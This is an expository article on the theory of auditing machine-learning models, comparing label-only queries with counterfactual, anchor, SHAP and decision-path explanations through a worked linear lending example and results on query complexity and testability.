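# What Explanations and Label Queries Can Certify in a Model Audit

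## What does each kind of audit show the auditor?

In a model audit, an outside party, the auditor, examines a machine-learning model, usually to find out whether it has some property that matters to a regulator or under a law. For example, the auditor might check whether a lending model treats two groups of applicants alike, or whether its decision changes when only the applicant's postcode changes. The party that holds the model, the provider, rarely wants to hand it over, since it may be a trade secret, so the auditor submits inputs and studies the answers.

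In a label-only audit, the provider returns only the model's decision, or label, for each input. In an audit with explanations, the provider also returns a local explanation, a statement of why the model made that decision on that input. Lenders in the United States already produce similar statements, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require creditors to give reasons for refusing a loan, according to the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020). Whether explanations let an auditor prove more than labels alone would, or use fewer queries, depends on exactly what the auditor receives and what it may assume.

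### The exchange

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes an audit as an exchange between a provider and an auditor. Before it begins, the two agree on one explanation method. The auditor then submits an input, and the provider returns a label and an explanation. The auditor either stops and gives a verdict, Yes or No, or chooses another input based on everything it has received so far. A label-only audit works the same way, but without the explanations. The auditor's query complexity is the number of inputs it submits before stopping.

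A small lending model will serve as the example from here on. The lender grants credit when

2·income − debt + 0.5·postcode − 3 ≥ 0.

Income and debt are in some convenient unit, postcode is a number the lender assigns to each district, and all three can take any real value. The left-hand side is the model's score, which the model computes before making a decision. The auditor does not see the formula. An auditor who did would worry about the 0.5, because postcode can stand in for race even when the data doesn't include race, a possibility that Yadav and colleagues raise about loan rejections.

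### One refused applicant

An applicant has income 1, debt 1 and postcode 0. The score is 2 − 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, so the lender refuses.

In a label-only audit, the auditor receives only the word "refused". It does not receive the −2, so it cannot tell this applicant from one who narrowly missed approval. It also has no information about which of the three features was responsible. It can still rule out every candidate model that would have granted this loan.

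A counterfactual explanation gives the auditor, along with the decision, an input that would have received the other decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. For that purpose, they allowed several counterfactuals per decision and left open how to measure the distance between inputs. Proving a theorem requires a tighter definition, so Yadav and colleagues take the counterfactual to be the closest input, in straight-line distance, that gets a different label.

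The refused applicant's score has to rise by 2, and it rises fastest in the direction (2, −1, 0.5). Since 2² + 1² + 0.5² = 5.25, the step is 2/5.25, or about 0.381, times that direction. The counterfactual is therefore an applicant with income 1.762, debt 0.619 and postcode 0.190, at a distance of 0.873 from the real one. By giving this counterfactual, the provider claims that the model grants credit at this point and that it refuses everyone nearer to the real applicant. The auditor can check the first claim with one more query, but the second covers infinitely many inputs.

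The choice of distance can change which features the explanation includes, even when the model stays the same. If the parties had instead agreed to add up the absolute changes in the features, the nearest successful applicant would have income 2, debt 1 and postcode 0, and the explanation would no longer include the postcode.

Anchors, by contrast, show where the decision stays the same. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced them as rules that give local "sufficient" conditions for a prediction. With numerical features, such a rule is a box, with one range per feature. For the refused applicant, a possible anchor is "income at most 1, debt at least 1, postcode between 0 and 1". The highest score in that box is 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 3 = −1.5, so the lender refuses everyone in it. An anchor's quality is described by its precision and coverage. Precision is the share of cases in the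 box that get the same decision as the original input. Here it is 1; at 0.95, the lender would grant one case in twenty. Coverage is the share of the whole population that falls in the box.

An anchor can give the auditor a great many labels from one query, but it can also mislead. In the box above, postcode changes the score by at most half a point, which is too little to change the decision for anyone in the box. A careless reader could see the same decision for all postcodes from 0 to 1 and conclude that postcode plays no part.

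A feature attribution gives each feature a number meant to show how much that feature contributed to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output, and divides the difference between that average and the actual output among the features, averaging over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. For a linear score with independent features, each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the average applicant has income 2, debt 1 and postcode 1, the average score is 0.5, and the refused applicant's attributions are −2 for income, 0 for debt and −0.5 for postcode. The attribution for debt is zero because the applicant's debt is average, even though the model uses debt.

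The base value and the three attributions add up to the applicant's exact score, 0.5 − 2 + 0 − 0.5 = −2. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and require the method to satisfy it. An auditor who receives the base value and the attributions can therefore compute the score, so some of the auditor's advantage over a label-only auditor may come mostly from knowing the score, not from the explanation.

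Attributions also depend on a reference point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along the straight line from a chosen baseline input to the input being explained. With a baseline of zero income, zero debt and postcode 0, the same applicant gets +2 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for postcode. These sum to 1, the difference between the applicant's score of −2 and the baseline's −3. Income therefore counts heavily against the applicant under SHAP and heavily in favour under Integrated Gradients. Both calculations are correct, but SHAP compares the applicant with the average person, while Integrated Gradients here compares them with someone who has no income or debt.

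Decision paths require a different kind of model, a decision tree, which puts an input through a sequence of tests. Suppose a second lender's tree first tests whether income is at least 2. If it is, the tree grants credit when debt is at most 3 and refuses otherwise. If it is not, the tree grants credit when postcode is at least 1 and refuses otherwise. For an applicant with income 1, debt 1 and postcode 0, the path is "income below 2, postcode below 1", which shows the auditor that the tree uses the postcode. For an applicant with income 3 and debt 1, the path is "income at least 2, debt at most 3", which is accurate but doesn't show the postcode test on the other branch.

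*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) puts many of these methods into one form. It defines a local explanation as a region around the input together with a simple classifier that should imitate the model inside that region. An anchor is a box with a constant classifier. Gradient-based methods amount to a small ball with a linear classifier, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model near the input, has roughly the same form. SHAP falls outside the definition, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge, because it is unclear what region or local classifier its numbers correspond to. An auditor who knows the region can collect labels inside it and check whether they agree with the explanation, but SHAP values provide no such region.

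### What it takes to certify a property

An audit certifies a property when the auditor reaches a verdict with a proven bound on the chance of error, under stated assumptions. "The lender discriminates" is too vague to certify, but a property such as the model's feature sensitivity is precise enough. Feature sensitivity is defined here over pairs of applicants who are identical except for their postcode. A pair is responsive if the two applicants receive different decisions, and the model's feature sensitivity is the share of pairs that are responsive.

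In the lending example, if each pair compares postcode 0 with postcode 1, the refused applicant's pair is not responsive, because moving to postcode 1 only raises the score to −1.5. The pair for someone with income 1.9 and debt 1 is responsive, because the score is −0.2 at postcode 0 and 0.3 at postcode 1. Changing the postcode changes the decision when 2·income − debt is at least 2.5 and below 3, so the model's sensitivity depends on how many pairs fall in that range.

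Yadav and colleagues state the guarantee for any property that one can measure by a number s between 0 and 1, with 0 meaning that the property is absent. The property must be testable, meaning that two models with identical labels everywhere cannot differ in it. An (ε, δ)-auditor then satisfies two conditions for every model in the class under consideration:

- if s is greater than ε, the auditor answers Yes with probability at least 1 − δ;
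- if s is exactly 0, the auditor answers No with certainty.

Here ε is the tolerance and δ the error probability. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a lender whose decisions change with the postcode in 3% of pairs will get a Yes at least 95% of the time. A lender with 0.4% responsive pairs might get either answer, because the definition doesn't require a particular answer when the share of responsive pairs, s, is above 0 but no higher than ε.

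"Yes" means that the property is present, even when the property is a fault, so a Yes on postcode sensitivity counts against the lender. A Yes is firmer than a No, because the auditor never gives a Yes to a model with s = 0. After a No, the model may still have sensitivity up to ε, or it may have more and the auditor missed it by chance. δ is a limit on how often the procedure misses a model whose sensitivity exceeds ε. It is not the probability that the lender is at fault after a No, which can't be calculated without a prior probability that the lender is at fault.

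Other papers use ε and δ differently. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, study the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. A provider passes their audit if the gap on the audited cases is at most ε. If ε is 0.1, a provider with a gap of 0.08 deserves to pass, because ε is the amount of unfairness the rule permits. An (ε, δ)-auditor with the same ε may or may not notice a property at 0.08. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg require their auditor to produce an estimate rather than a verdict, and the estimate must lie within stated tolerances of the true quantity with probability at least 1 − δ.

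### Four assumptions behind a guarantee

Any such guarantee depends on assumptions about the provider and about what the auditor can do. Four of these assumptions account for most of the differences between the theorems, and they can vary independently.

Yadav and colleagues assume that the labels are true, meaning that the provider answers with the decisions of the model under audit. They concede that if the provider used some other model to produce every label and explanation, the auditor could not detect the switch from the answers alone. Godinot and colleagues drop the assumption and treat the provider as an adversary that alters its answers to pass the audit.

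One kind of audit checks whether the explanations are true. A provider may have good reason to be honest about labels, for instance because the auditor already holds some cases with known decisions, and still make up its explanations. The lender in the example could return the applicant with income 2, debt 1 and postcode 0 instead of the true nearest counterfactual. A label query would confirm that this applicant gets the loan, but the explanation would hide the role of the postcode. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg motivate their work with a similar case, a hypothetical company that screens job applications and distorts its explanations to look fair.

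Audits differ in whether the auditor can choose its inputs. In *XAudit*, it may submit any point, including applicants who do not exist. This is a large advantage when testing feature sensitivity, because the auditor can construct two people with the same income and debt but different postcodes, while random draws from a real population may never include such a pair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor has only random draws. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) distinguishes obtaining an input from evaluating the model on it, and counts the two separately. It also distinguishes fresh real cases, whose randomness nobody controls, from synthetic ones that both parties can generate with a shared program and a random seed from a source such as a public lottery. Synthetic cases are usually easier to obtain, but the audit's verdict then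 applies to the program's population, which is rarely the one the auditor cares about.

Yadav and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the class of the hidden model, for example that it is linear, and lacks only the weights. This assumption affects how much the auditor can learn from an explanation. If the lender's model must be linear, the shift of 0.190 in postcode in a single counterfactual is evidence about how the model treats every possible applicant. If the model could have any shape, the same shift is evidence about only one point on the boundary, and the lender might ignore postcodes everywhere else. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg make no assumption about the class. If an auditor relies on such an assumption and it is wrong, the bound on error no longer applies. This would happen if a lender applied the linear formula to most people and a special postcode rule to the rich, because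 its model would then be outside the linear class.

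## What can label queries certify, and how many are needed?

Label queries can certify a property only if knowing the model's label on every input would be enough to determine it. Yadav and colleagues call this condition testability. It requires that s(h₁) = s(h₂) whenever models h₁ and h₂ give the same label on every input, where s(h) is the degree to which model h has the property.

Feature sensitivity is testable. If two models agree on every applicant, any pair of applicants that gets different decisions from one model also gets different decisions from the other, so both models have the same share of responsive pairs. The exact weight on postcode is not testable, because formulas with different weights can grant the same loans. For example, doubling every number in the lender's formula gives 4·income − 2·debt + postcode − 6 ≥ 0, which raises the postcode weight from 0.5 to 1 without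 changing any decision.

For an untestable property, no number of label queries is enough, even if the auditor submits every possible input. Take two models that give every input the same label, one with s = 0 and the other with s above the tolerance ε. The auditor's first query gets the same answer from both, so its second query is the same too, and so on to the end of the audit. Even if the auditor makes some choices at random, it answers Yes with the same probability for both models. But an (ε, δ)-auditor must answer Yes with probability 0 for the first model and at least 1 − δ for the second, so no auditor that relies only on label queries can meet the definition.

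### Questions about training

Many questions a regulator might ask about a model concern how the provider trained it, such as whether it used a particular person's data. The answers are usually untestable. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied providers that claim to have removed someone's data from a trained model. They found that two datasets with no records in common can produce the same model. Developers usually train neural networks in small steps, each based on an average over a small batch of records, and a different batch can have almost the same average. A provider can therefore replace every batch that contains the person's record with one that doesn't, and still get the same parameters to within numerical noise.

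Even an auditor who could read all the parameters, which give far more information than labels, could not tell whether the record was used. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a provider can offer for audit is that it ran a particular algorithm. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) accordingly assumes much more access than label queries give, including knowledge of the learning and unlearning algorithms and the model's initial weights.

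It is also hard to prove that a provider did use certain data. In a membership inference attack, someone guesses whether a record was in the training set, typically from the model's loss on it (a measure of how badly the model predicts the record), which requires more access than label queries give. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that such an attack is not proof, because nobody can bound its rate of false accusations. That would require knowing how the model would have behaved without the record, and outsiders can't retrain a large commercial model without it. Comparing the record with newer material that the model cannot have seen doesn't solve the problem, because newer material differs in other ways, such as the dates it mentions.

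Zhang and colleagues allow some exceptions. In one, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article before posting it, and later ranks all billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model never saw the article, the true number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of landing among the 1,000 lowest, so a false accusation has at most that probability. The property is still untestable in the strict sense, because a model could assign the right number a low loss by coincidence. That coincidence is improbable because the publisher drew the number at random before training, a step missing from the ordinary case.

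An auditor also cannot test whether training was private. A training algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record only slightly changes the probability of each model it might produce. This property depends on all the models the algorithm could have produced, and the auditor has only one of them. Yadav and colleagues exclude privacy and data deletion from their method because both are properties of the learning algorithm.

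Even an auditor with access to the training algorithm may be unable to verify that it is differentially private. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, let the auditor run the algorithm on datasets of its choice and found that verification takes an infeasible number of runs at the privacy levels usually considered reasonable. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, prove that for every differentially private training algorithm there is another that violates privacy to an arbitrary degree, and that no computationally feasible set of queries can tell the two apart. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does.

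### Proving presence and proving absence

Postcode sensitivity is testable, but its presence is much easier to prove than its absence. One responsive pair, such as the two applicants with income 1.9 and debt 1 at postcodes 0 and 1, proves that the model is sensitive to postcode. The proof needs no statistics. It also needs no assumption about how the model works inside, and anyone with query access can repeat it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts both of these among the advantages of black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only outputs. The lender could object only that the model has changed since, that it answers at random, or that it gave the auditor different answers from those it gives customers.

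No single pair can prove that a model ignores postcodes. Even if the label stays the same within each of a thousand pairs, the model may still use postcodes for applicants the auditor hasn't tested. The auditor could try every input if there were few enough. A lender that sorts applicants into 100 income bands, 100 debt bands and 50 districts has 500,000 possible inputs, and a script could submit them all. With twenty features of ten values each, there are 10²⁰ inputs, which would take over three million years at a million queries a second. For most models, then, the auditor has to rely on knowledge of the model's class or settle for a statistical limit.

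### The random-pair test

To get a statistical limit, the auditor draws pairs at random and submits both applicants in each. It answers Yes as soon as it finds a responsive pair, and No if it tries m pairs without finding one.

If the model's sensitivity is s, each pair is unresponsive with probability 1 − s, and m independent pairs are all unresponsive with probability (1 − s)^m. When s is greater than ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To keep the chance of a miss down to δ, the auditor therefore needs

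m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ).

Yadav and colleagues give this as O((1/ε) log(1/δ)) pairs, where the O means constant factors are left out. This bound holds for every class of model. The test also meets the other half of the definition, since it can never return Yes for a model with no responsive pairs.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 300 pairs, but solving 0.99^m ≤ 0.05 directly shows that 299 pairs, or 598 queries, are enough. If no pair is responsive, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that the model's sensitivity is under 1%, but not that it is zero. A lender whose decisions depend on postcode in 0.1% of pairs would pass the same test 74% of the time.

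Cutting the error probability fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, only raises the number of pairs from 299 to 688. Cutting the tolerance ε by the same factor would require about 50 times as many pairs, because the number grows in proportion to 1/ε.

The result also depends on how the auditor draws the pairs. If the auditor of the lending model draws income and debt uniformly between 0 and 10, 2.5% of pairs are responsive, and 299 pairs would miss the sensitivity about 0.05% of the time. If the auditor draws both between 0 and 100, most applicants are far from the borderline, only 0.25% of pairs are responsive, and 299 pairs would miss the sensitivity 47% of the time. The model is the same in both audits, so "under 1%" means little unless the auditor also states the population sampled.

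In 2023, Yadav and colleagues ran random testing on decision trees until it found a responsive pair. For trees trained on a credit-default dataset, with sex as the audited feature, this took an average of 176 queries at a maximum depth of 9, 276 at depth 12 and 905 at depth 15. The three trees were almost equally accurate (80.6% to 81.7%), so an auditor could not have used their accuracy to judge how long to keep testing. On a forest-cover dataset, the averages were between 9 and 17 queries.

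An auditor that knows nothing about the model can't do much better than the random test by choosing pairs cleverly. Suppose it tests 30 pairs and may choose each one based on the earlier answers. Until it finds a responsive pair, it proceeds exactly as it would for a model that ignores postcodes. If all possible pairs are divided into 100 equal groups, the 30 pairs fall in at most 30 of them, so at least one group has no more than a 30% chance of being tested. A model that uses the postcode only in that group has a sensitivity of 1% and escapes detection at least 70% of the time. By the same argument, an auditor that wants to catch every such model with 95% probability needs at least 95 pairs, about a third of the number the random test uses.

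Fischer (2024), in *A basic lower bound for property testing*, proved a general version of this idea. For any property that some inputs satisfy and others are far from satisfying, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. The special case that matters here was already known. If each responsive pair is a 1 and each unresponsive pair a 0, the auditor has to tell a string of all zeros from a string with a share ε of ones. *A Survey of Quantum Property Testing* (2013) states that this takes an ordinary computer on the order of 1/ε queries.

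### Rare behaviour

The number of queries needed, which grows as 1/ε, is manageable for behaviour that affects one applicant in a hundred but soon becomes impractical for rarer behaviour. The figures below are for an error probability of 5%.

| Sensitivity to rule out | Pairs needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 58 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,912 |
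| One in a million | About 3 million | About 6 million |

An auditor with a specific suspicion can use far fewer pairs. Suppose the lender applies a special postcode rule to the rich, who are one applicant in 1,000, and the rule changes the decision in a fifth of their pairs. Over the whole population, the sensitivity is 0.02%, and the auditor needs about 15,000 pairs to detect it reliably. If the auditor draws only rich applicants, the sensitivity is 20% and 14 pairs are enough. But a No from those 14 pairs would apply only to the rich, and the auditor has to think of testing them separately.

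Sometimes the auditor can't guess which inputs to test. Bell and colleagues show that a provider can give a deployed model a hidden behaviour that only the holder of a secret key can trigger. To anyone without the key, the model is computationally indistinguishable from a clean one. The behaviour is testable by the definition above, since it changes the output on some inputs, but under the same assumption about digital signatures, no auditor with realistic computing power will find those inputs. Testability is therefore only a minimum requirement. It guarantees that the full list of the model's decisions contains the answer, but the auditor may be unable to find it.

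### When the auditor knows the class of model

The lower bound of 1/ε applies when the answer on one pair reveals nothing about the others. If the auditor knows the model's class, a single answer can rule out many candidate models.

For a finite class, Yadav and colleagues have the auditor keep a list of every model consistent with the answers so far. The auditor stops and returns Yes when every remaining model has a sensitivity above ε, and No when every one is at or below ε. To choose the next query, the auditor finds the smallest number of models that any answer could remove for each input, then picks the input where that number is largest. If each query removes half the list, ten queries reduce about 1,000 models to one, and twenty do the same for about a million.

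Suppose the auditor knows the lender's formula except for the postcode weight, which is a multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. The auditor submits an applicant with income 1.5, debt 0.05 and postcode 1, whose score is the unknown weight minus 0.05. If the lender refuses the loan, the weight must be 0, which proves that postcode has no effect. If the lender grants it, ten candidate weights remain, and each gives a sensitivity of at least 0.5% when income and debt are drawn between 0 and 10. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the auditor can then stop and answer Yes without learning which of the ten is right. The random-pair test would need up to 2,995 pairs at that tolerance, and could never prove that postcode has no effect.

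How much this helps depends on the class. Suppose it contains a million models that each use the postcode for only one pair, a different pair for each model, and one more model that ignores postcodes. Each unresponsive pair rules out only one candidate, so the auditor may have to try every pair. Even when the method needs few queries, it can be slow to run, because the auditor has to compare every possible input against every remaining model. The proof also assumes that the auditor can calculate each candidate's sensitivity exactly.

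Yadav and colleagues prove that any method that can identify the model exactly in T chosen queries can also audit it in T queries, because the auditor can then calculate the property directly. The converse is false because an audit can end long before the auditor knows the model, as the example with ten remaining candidates shows.

An auditor can't learn a linear model with real-valued weights exactly, because a finite number of yes-or-no answers can't determine a real number exactly. The auditor can approximate the weights to within Δ in O(d log(1/Δ)) queries, where d is the number of features. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ because a well-chosen query roughly halves the set of weights still possible. Ten halvings narrow one weight to about a thousandth of its original range, so twenty weights need about 200 queries to reach that precision.

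An auditor who only approximates the weights might confuse a weight of zero with a very small one. Yadav and colleagues address this by proving that a small weight makes few pairs responsive. For inputs of bounded size, a feature with two values, and the other weights scaled to a standard length, the sensitivity is at most C·|w|, where w is the weight on the audited feature and C depends only on the number of features. The auditor learns the weights to within Δ = ε/(2C), then answers No if its estimate of w is at most Δ in size and Yes otherwise. If w is zero, the estimate can't exceed Δ in size, so the answer is No. If the sensitivity is above ε, then |w| is above ε/C = 2Δ, so the estimate exceeds Δ in size and the answer is Yes. The audit has zero probability of error and uses O(d log(2C/ε)) queries, or roughly d log(1/ε) for a fixed number of features.

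Leaving out constant factors, learning a model with 20 features takes about 200 queries at a tolerance of 0.1%, while random pairs take 5,990. At a tolerance of one in a million, learning takes about 400 queries and random pairs take 6 million. With 1,000 features and a tolerance of 1%, learning takes about 6,600 queries and random pairs take 598, so an auditor who only wants a rough limit on a large model does better with random pairs, which ignore the model's structure. Truthful counterfactuals can reduce the number of queries needed for learning much further.

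A Yes can still be valid when the auditor is wrong about the model's class, although a No may be worthless. An auditor who believes that the lender's model is linear expects a single income threshold for each postcode and can search for the thresholds by bisection. It fixes debt at 1 and tries incomes of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 1.875 with both postcodes. At 1.875, the lender refuses the applicant with postcode 0 and accepts the one with postcode 1. This takes eight queries to produce a responsive pair, whereas random draws between 0 and 10 would take 40 pairs on average. The pair proves sensitivity whether or not the model is linear, because the auditor used the assumption only to choose its queries. If the two thresholds had been the same, the auditor would have had to rely on linearity to conclude that postcode has no effect on anyone.

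### When testing is cheaper than learning

An auditor might therefore want to check the assumption about the class before relying on it. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many labels are needed to tell whether a function belongs to a class or is far from it. A function is far from a class if at least a fraction ε of its labels would have to change for it to belong.

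The obvious test is to learn the best-fitting member of the class and compare its predictions with the model's labels on fresh inputs. *On active and passive testing* (2013) shows that this takes O(1/ε) more labels than learning alone, provided that the learner always outputs a member of the class. Testing therefore never needs many more labels than learning, and the remaining question is when it needs far fewer.

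For linear classifiers, the number of labels needed depends on which inputs the auditor can query. Matulef, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Halfspaces*, let the tester choose any input and assumed a known, standard distribution, such as the Gaussian. The number of queries then depends only on ε, so a model with a million features needs no more queries than one with ten. Balcan, Blais and colleagues (2011), in *Active Property Testing*, restricted the tester to labelling cases from a random pool, because made-up cases are meaningless in many applications. With n features and Gaussian data, on the order of √n labels are enough for testing, while learning needs on the order of n. For 10,000 features, that is about 100 labels for testing and about 10,000 for learning, again ignoring constants.

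The advantage disappears when the auditor receives only random cases from an unknown distribution. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples*, proved that testing then takes on the order of n/ε samples, no fewer than learning. An auditor who has only a lender's past decisions and cannot submit new applicants is in roughly this position.

The number of labels needed depends on the class of models as much as on the type of access. Balcan and colleagues consider models that accept inputs in up to d separate intervals, as a lender might do with income bands. Testing whether a model has this form takes a number of labels that doesn't depend on d, while learning the model takes at least on the order of d. For models that copy one of n yes-or-no features, they found that testing from a random pool takes on the order of log n labels, the same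 as learning.

There is no general rule for telling these cases apart in advance. The number of random samples needed to learn a class grows with its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) points out that the VC dimension is not in general a lower limit on the number of samples needed for testing. *Testing Properties of Edge Distributions* (2026) still lists as an open problem which classes are much easier to test than to learn when the distribution is unknown.

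At very small tolerances, the difference can stop mattering. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) deals with models that depend on at most k of their n features. If a learner can identify such models exactly from chosen queries, then, under mild conditions on the class, testing takes O(1/ε) queries plus a fixed number that depends on k. Once ε is small enough, the 1/ε term accounts for nearly all of the queries, and Fischer's theorem shows that no tester can avoid it.

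A successful test of the model's class can show that the lender's model agrees with some linear model on all but 1% of applicants, but the special postcode rule for the rich could affect only applicants within that 1%. Reducing the 1% to 0.01% takes about a hundred times as many queries, and no finite number of queries can reduce it to zero when the inputs are real numbers. An auditor who can't try every input therefore needs evidence about the model's class from a source other than its labels to certify that postcode has no effect at all.

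## How many queries can truthful explanations save?

If the provider returns true labels and explanations, the number of queries the auditor saves depends mostly on the type of explanation. Yadav and colleagues worked this out for feature sensitivity in linear classifiers and decision trees. For a linear classifier, one counterfactual is enough, while anchors may save no queries. For a decision tree, an auditor who receives decision paths needs at most about as many queries as the tree has nodes. In the 2024 journal version, Yadav and colleagues draw the same conclusions and add that decision paths and typical anchors save many queries on average.

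### One counterfactual for a linear model

An auditor who knows that a model is linear can submit any applicant and check whether the counterfactual has a different postcode. The auditor answers Yes if it does and No otherwise.

To see why this works, write the score as w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. A step v changes the score by w·v. Any step has a part that runs along w and a part at right angles to it, and only the part along w changes the score. The other part just makes the step longer. The shortest step to the boundary is therefore a multiple of w:

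v = λw, where λ = −(w·x + b)/‖w‖².

The applicant and the counterfactual get different decisions, so λ can't be zero. The change in postcode is λ times the postcode weight, so it is zero exactly when the weight is zero. If the features can take any real value, a linear model has responsive pairs exactly when the weight is not zero, which makes both answers correct. With no chance of error, this is an (ε, 0)-auditor for every ε, and it uses one query regardless of the number of features.

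For the refused applicant, the step from (1, 1, 0) to (1.762, 0.619, 0.190) is 0.381 times the weights. Its postcode entry, 0.190, is not zero, so the auditor answers Yes. If the lender removed postcode from its formula, the counterfactual would be (1.8, 0.6, 0) and the auditor would answer No. That No would prove that postcode affects nobody, which random pairs can never prove.

An approved applicant has no nearest refused applicant. The lender grants credit at a score of exactly 0, so some other refused applicant is always slightly closer to the boundary. Yadav and colleagues have the provider continue a tiny distance past the boundary in the same direction, which keeps the step parallel to the weights.

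Ignoring constant factors, one counterfactual replaces about 200 label queries for a model with 20 features at a tolerance of 0.1%, because it carries roughly as much information. Each label provides one bit, while a counterfactual provides about 200 bits, since it has 20 coordinates and each is accurate to about one part in a thousand, or about 10 bits.

Much of that information comes from the claim that nobody nearer gets the loan. Suppose again that the auditor knows everything except the postcode weight, which is a multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. The label "refused" for the original applicant rules out none of the eleven candidates. The label "granted" for the counterfactual rules out the weights below 0.5 and leaves six. With any weight above 0.5, someone nearer would get the loan, so the claim of nearness rules out five more and leaves only 0.5. When Yadav and colleagues illustrate their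 general method with counterfactuals, they check each candidate model against the two labels but not against the claim of nearness.

The counterfactual also reveals the lender's trade secret. It lies on the boundary, so the constant b follows from 2 × 1.762 − 0.619 + 0.5 × 0.190 = 3, although the auditor needs only the proportions of the weights, as Yadav and colleagues point out. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, which studies how an outsider could copy a model, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove this in general. Their result includes logistic regression, which also compares a linear score with a threshold. They note that regulated fields such as banking often restrict nonlinear models, so many real lenders may be in this position.

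### When the parties choose another distance

The one-query auditor depends on straight-line distance. If the provider instead adds up the absolute changes in the features, the refused applicant's counterfactual is (2, 1, 0). Income has the largest weight, so the smallest change that gets the loan is to income alone. The auditor learns that no other weight is larger in absolute value, but learns nothing else about postcode. If it applied the same rule, it would wrongly answer No.

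Otto and colleagues show that the number of counterfactuals needed to copy a linear model depends on whether the distance is differentiable, meaning that it has no corners. Straight-line distance has no corners, so one counterfactual determines the direction of the weights. The sum of absolute changes and the largest change in any one feature both have corners, and at a corner many different directions fit the same answer. For these distances, they give a method that uses p + 1 counterfactuals for a model with p features, provided that the first applicant is not already on the boundary. That is 4 counterfactuals for the example lender and 21 for a model with 20 features.

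An auditor who only wants to know whether the model uses postcode can find out with two queries. Otto and colleagues prove that an applicant's distance from the counterfactual is the absolute value of the applicant's score divided by a constant shared by all applicants. The auditor can submit the same applicant twice, changing only the postcode. At postcode 0, income has to rise from 1 to 2, a distance of 1. At postcode 1, it has to rise from 1 to 1.75, a distance of 0.75. The distances differ, so the model uses postcode. If the labels and distances had been the same, the postcode weight would have to be zero. If the labels had differed, the two applicants would already have been a responsive pair.

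The provider could also return a robust counterfactual, which Otto and colleagues define as the nearest point where the decision stays changed even after any small shift of a given size. Such a point lies past the boundary, so a small change in the applicant's circumstances doesn't undo the approval. With straight-line distance, the step is still parallel to the weights, so one robust counterfactual still shows whether the model uses postcode.

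### What the answer depends on

A Yes from a counterfactual is valid for any model, linear or not. Suppose the nearest counterfactual has a different postcode from the original applicant. If the auditor changes only the postcode back, the result is closer to the original applicant than the counterfactual was, so it must get the original decision. The counterfactual gets the other decision and differs from this result only in postcode, so the two are a responsive pair.

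In the example, the lender refuses a loan to someone with income 1.762 and debt 0.619 at postcode 0, where the score is −0.095, but grants it to the same person at postcode 0.190. The auditor can confirm this with two more queries, one for each postcode, which gives it a proof of sensitivity that depends only on the labels.

A No answer lacks that support because it depends on the model being linear. If the lender had a postcode rule only for rich applicants, the nearest counterfactual for a poor applicant might change only income and debt.

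A No also depends on the provider finding the exact nearest counterfactual. The nearest counterfactual that keeps the postcode at 0 is (1.8, 0.6, 0), at a distance of 0.894. The true nearest one changes the postcode and is at 0.873. An explanation that uses a counterfactual only 2.5% farther away than the nearest can therefore hide the postcode completely.

A provider might return that explanation for innocent reasons. Advice to applicants is more useful if it leaves out features they can't easily change, and search tools often allow for this. For example, the solver in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) supports "actionability" requirements, which limit the changes a counterfactual may include. If the provider freezes the postcode, no counterfactual changes it, so the auditor always answers No. The parties need to agree before the audit to use unrestricted counterfactuals,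 even if applicants receive restricted ones.

Features that come in whole units cause a similar problem. Suppose the postcode weight is 1, income and debt are whole numbers, and the postcode is 0 or 1. The nearest successful applicant to (1, 1, 0) is (2, 1, 0), which has the same postcode. But the lender refuses an applicant with income 1 and debt 0 at postcode 0, and accepts the same applicant at postcode 1. The auditor's No would therefore be wrong, even though the model is linear and the provider is honest and exact. The theorem assumes that every feature can take any real value, which isn't true of sex or marital status.

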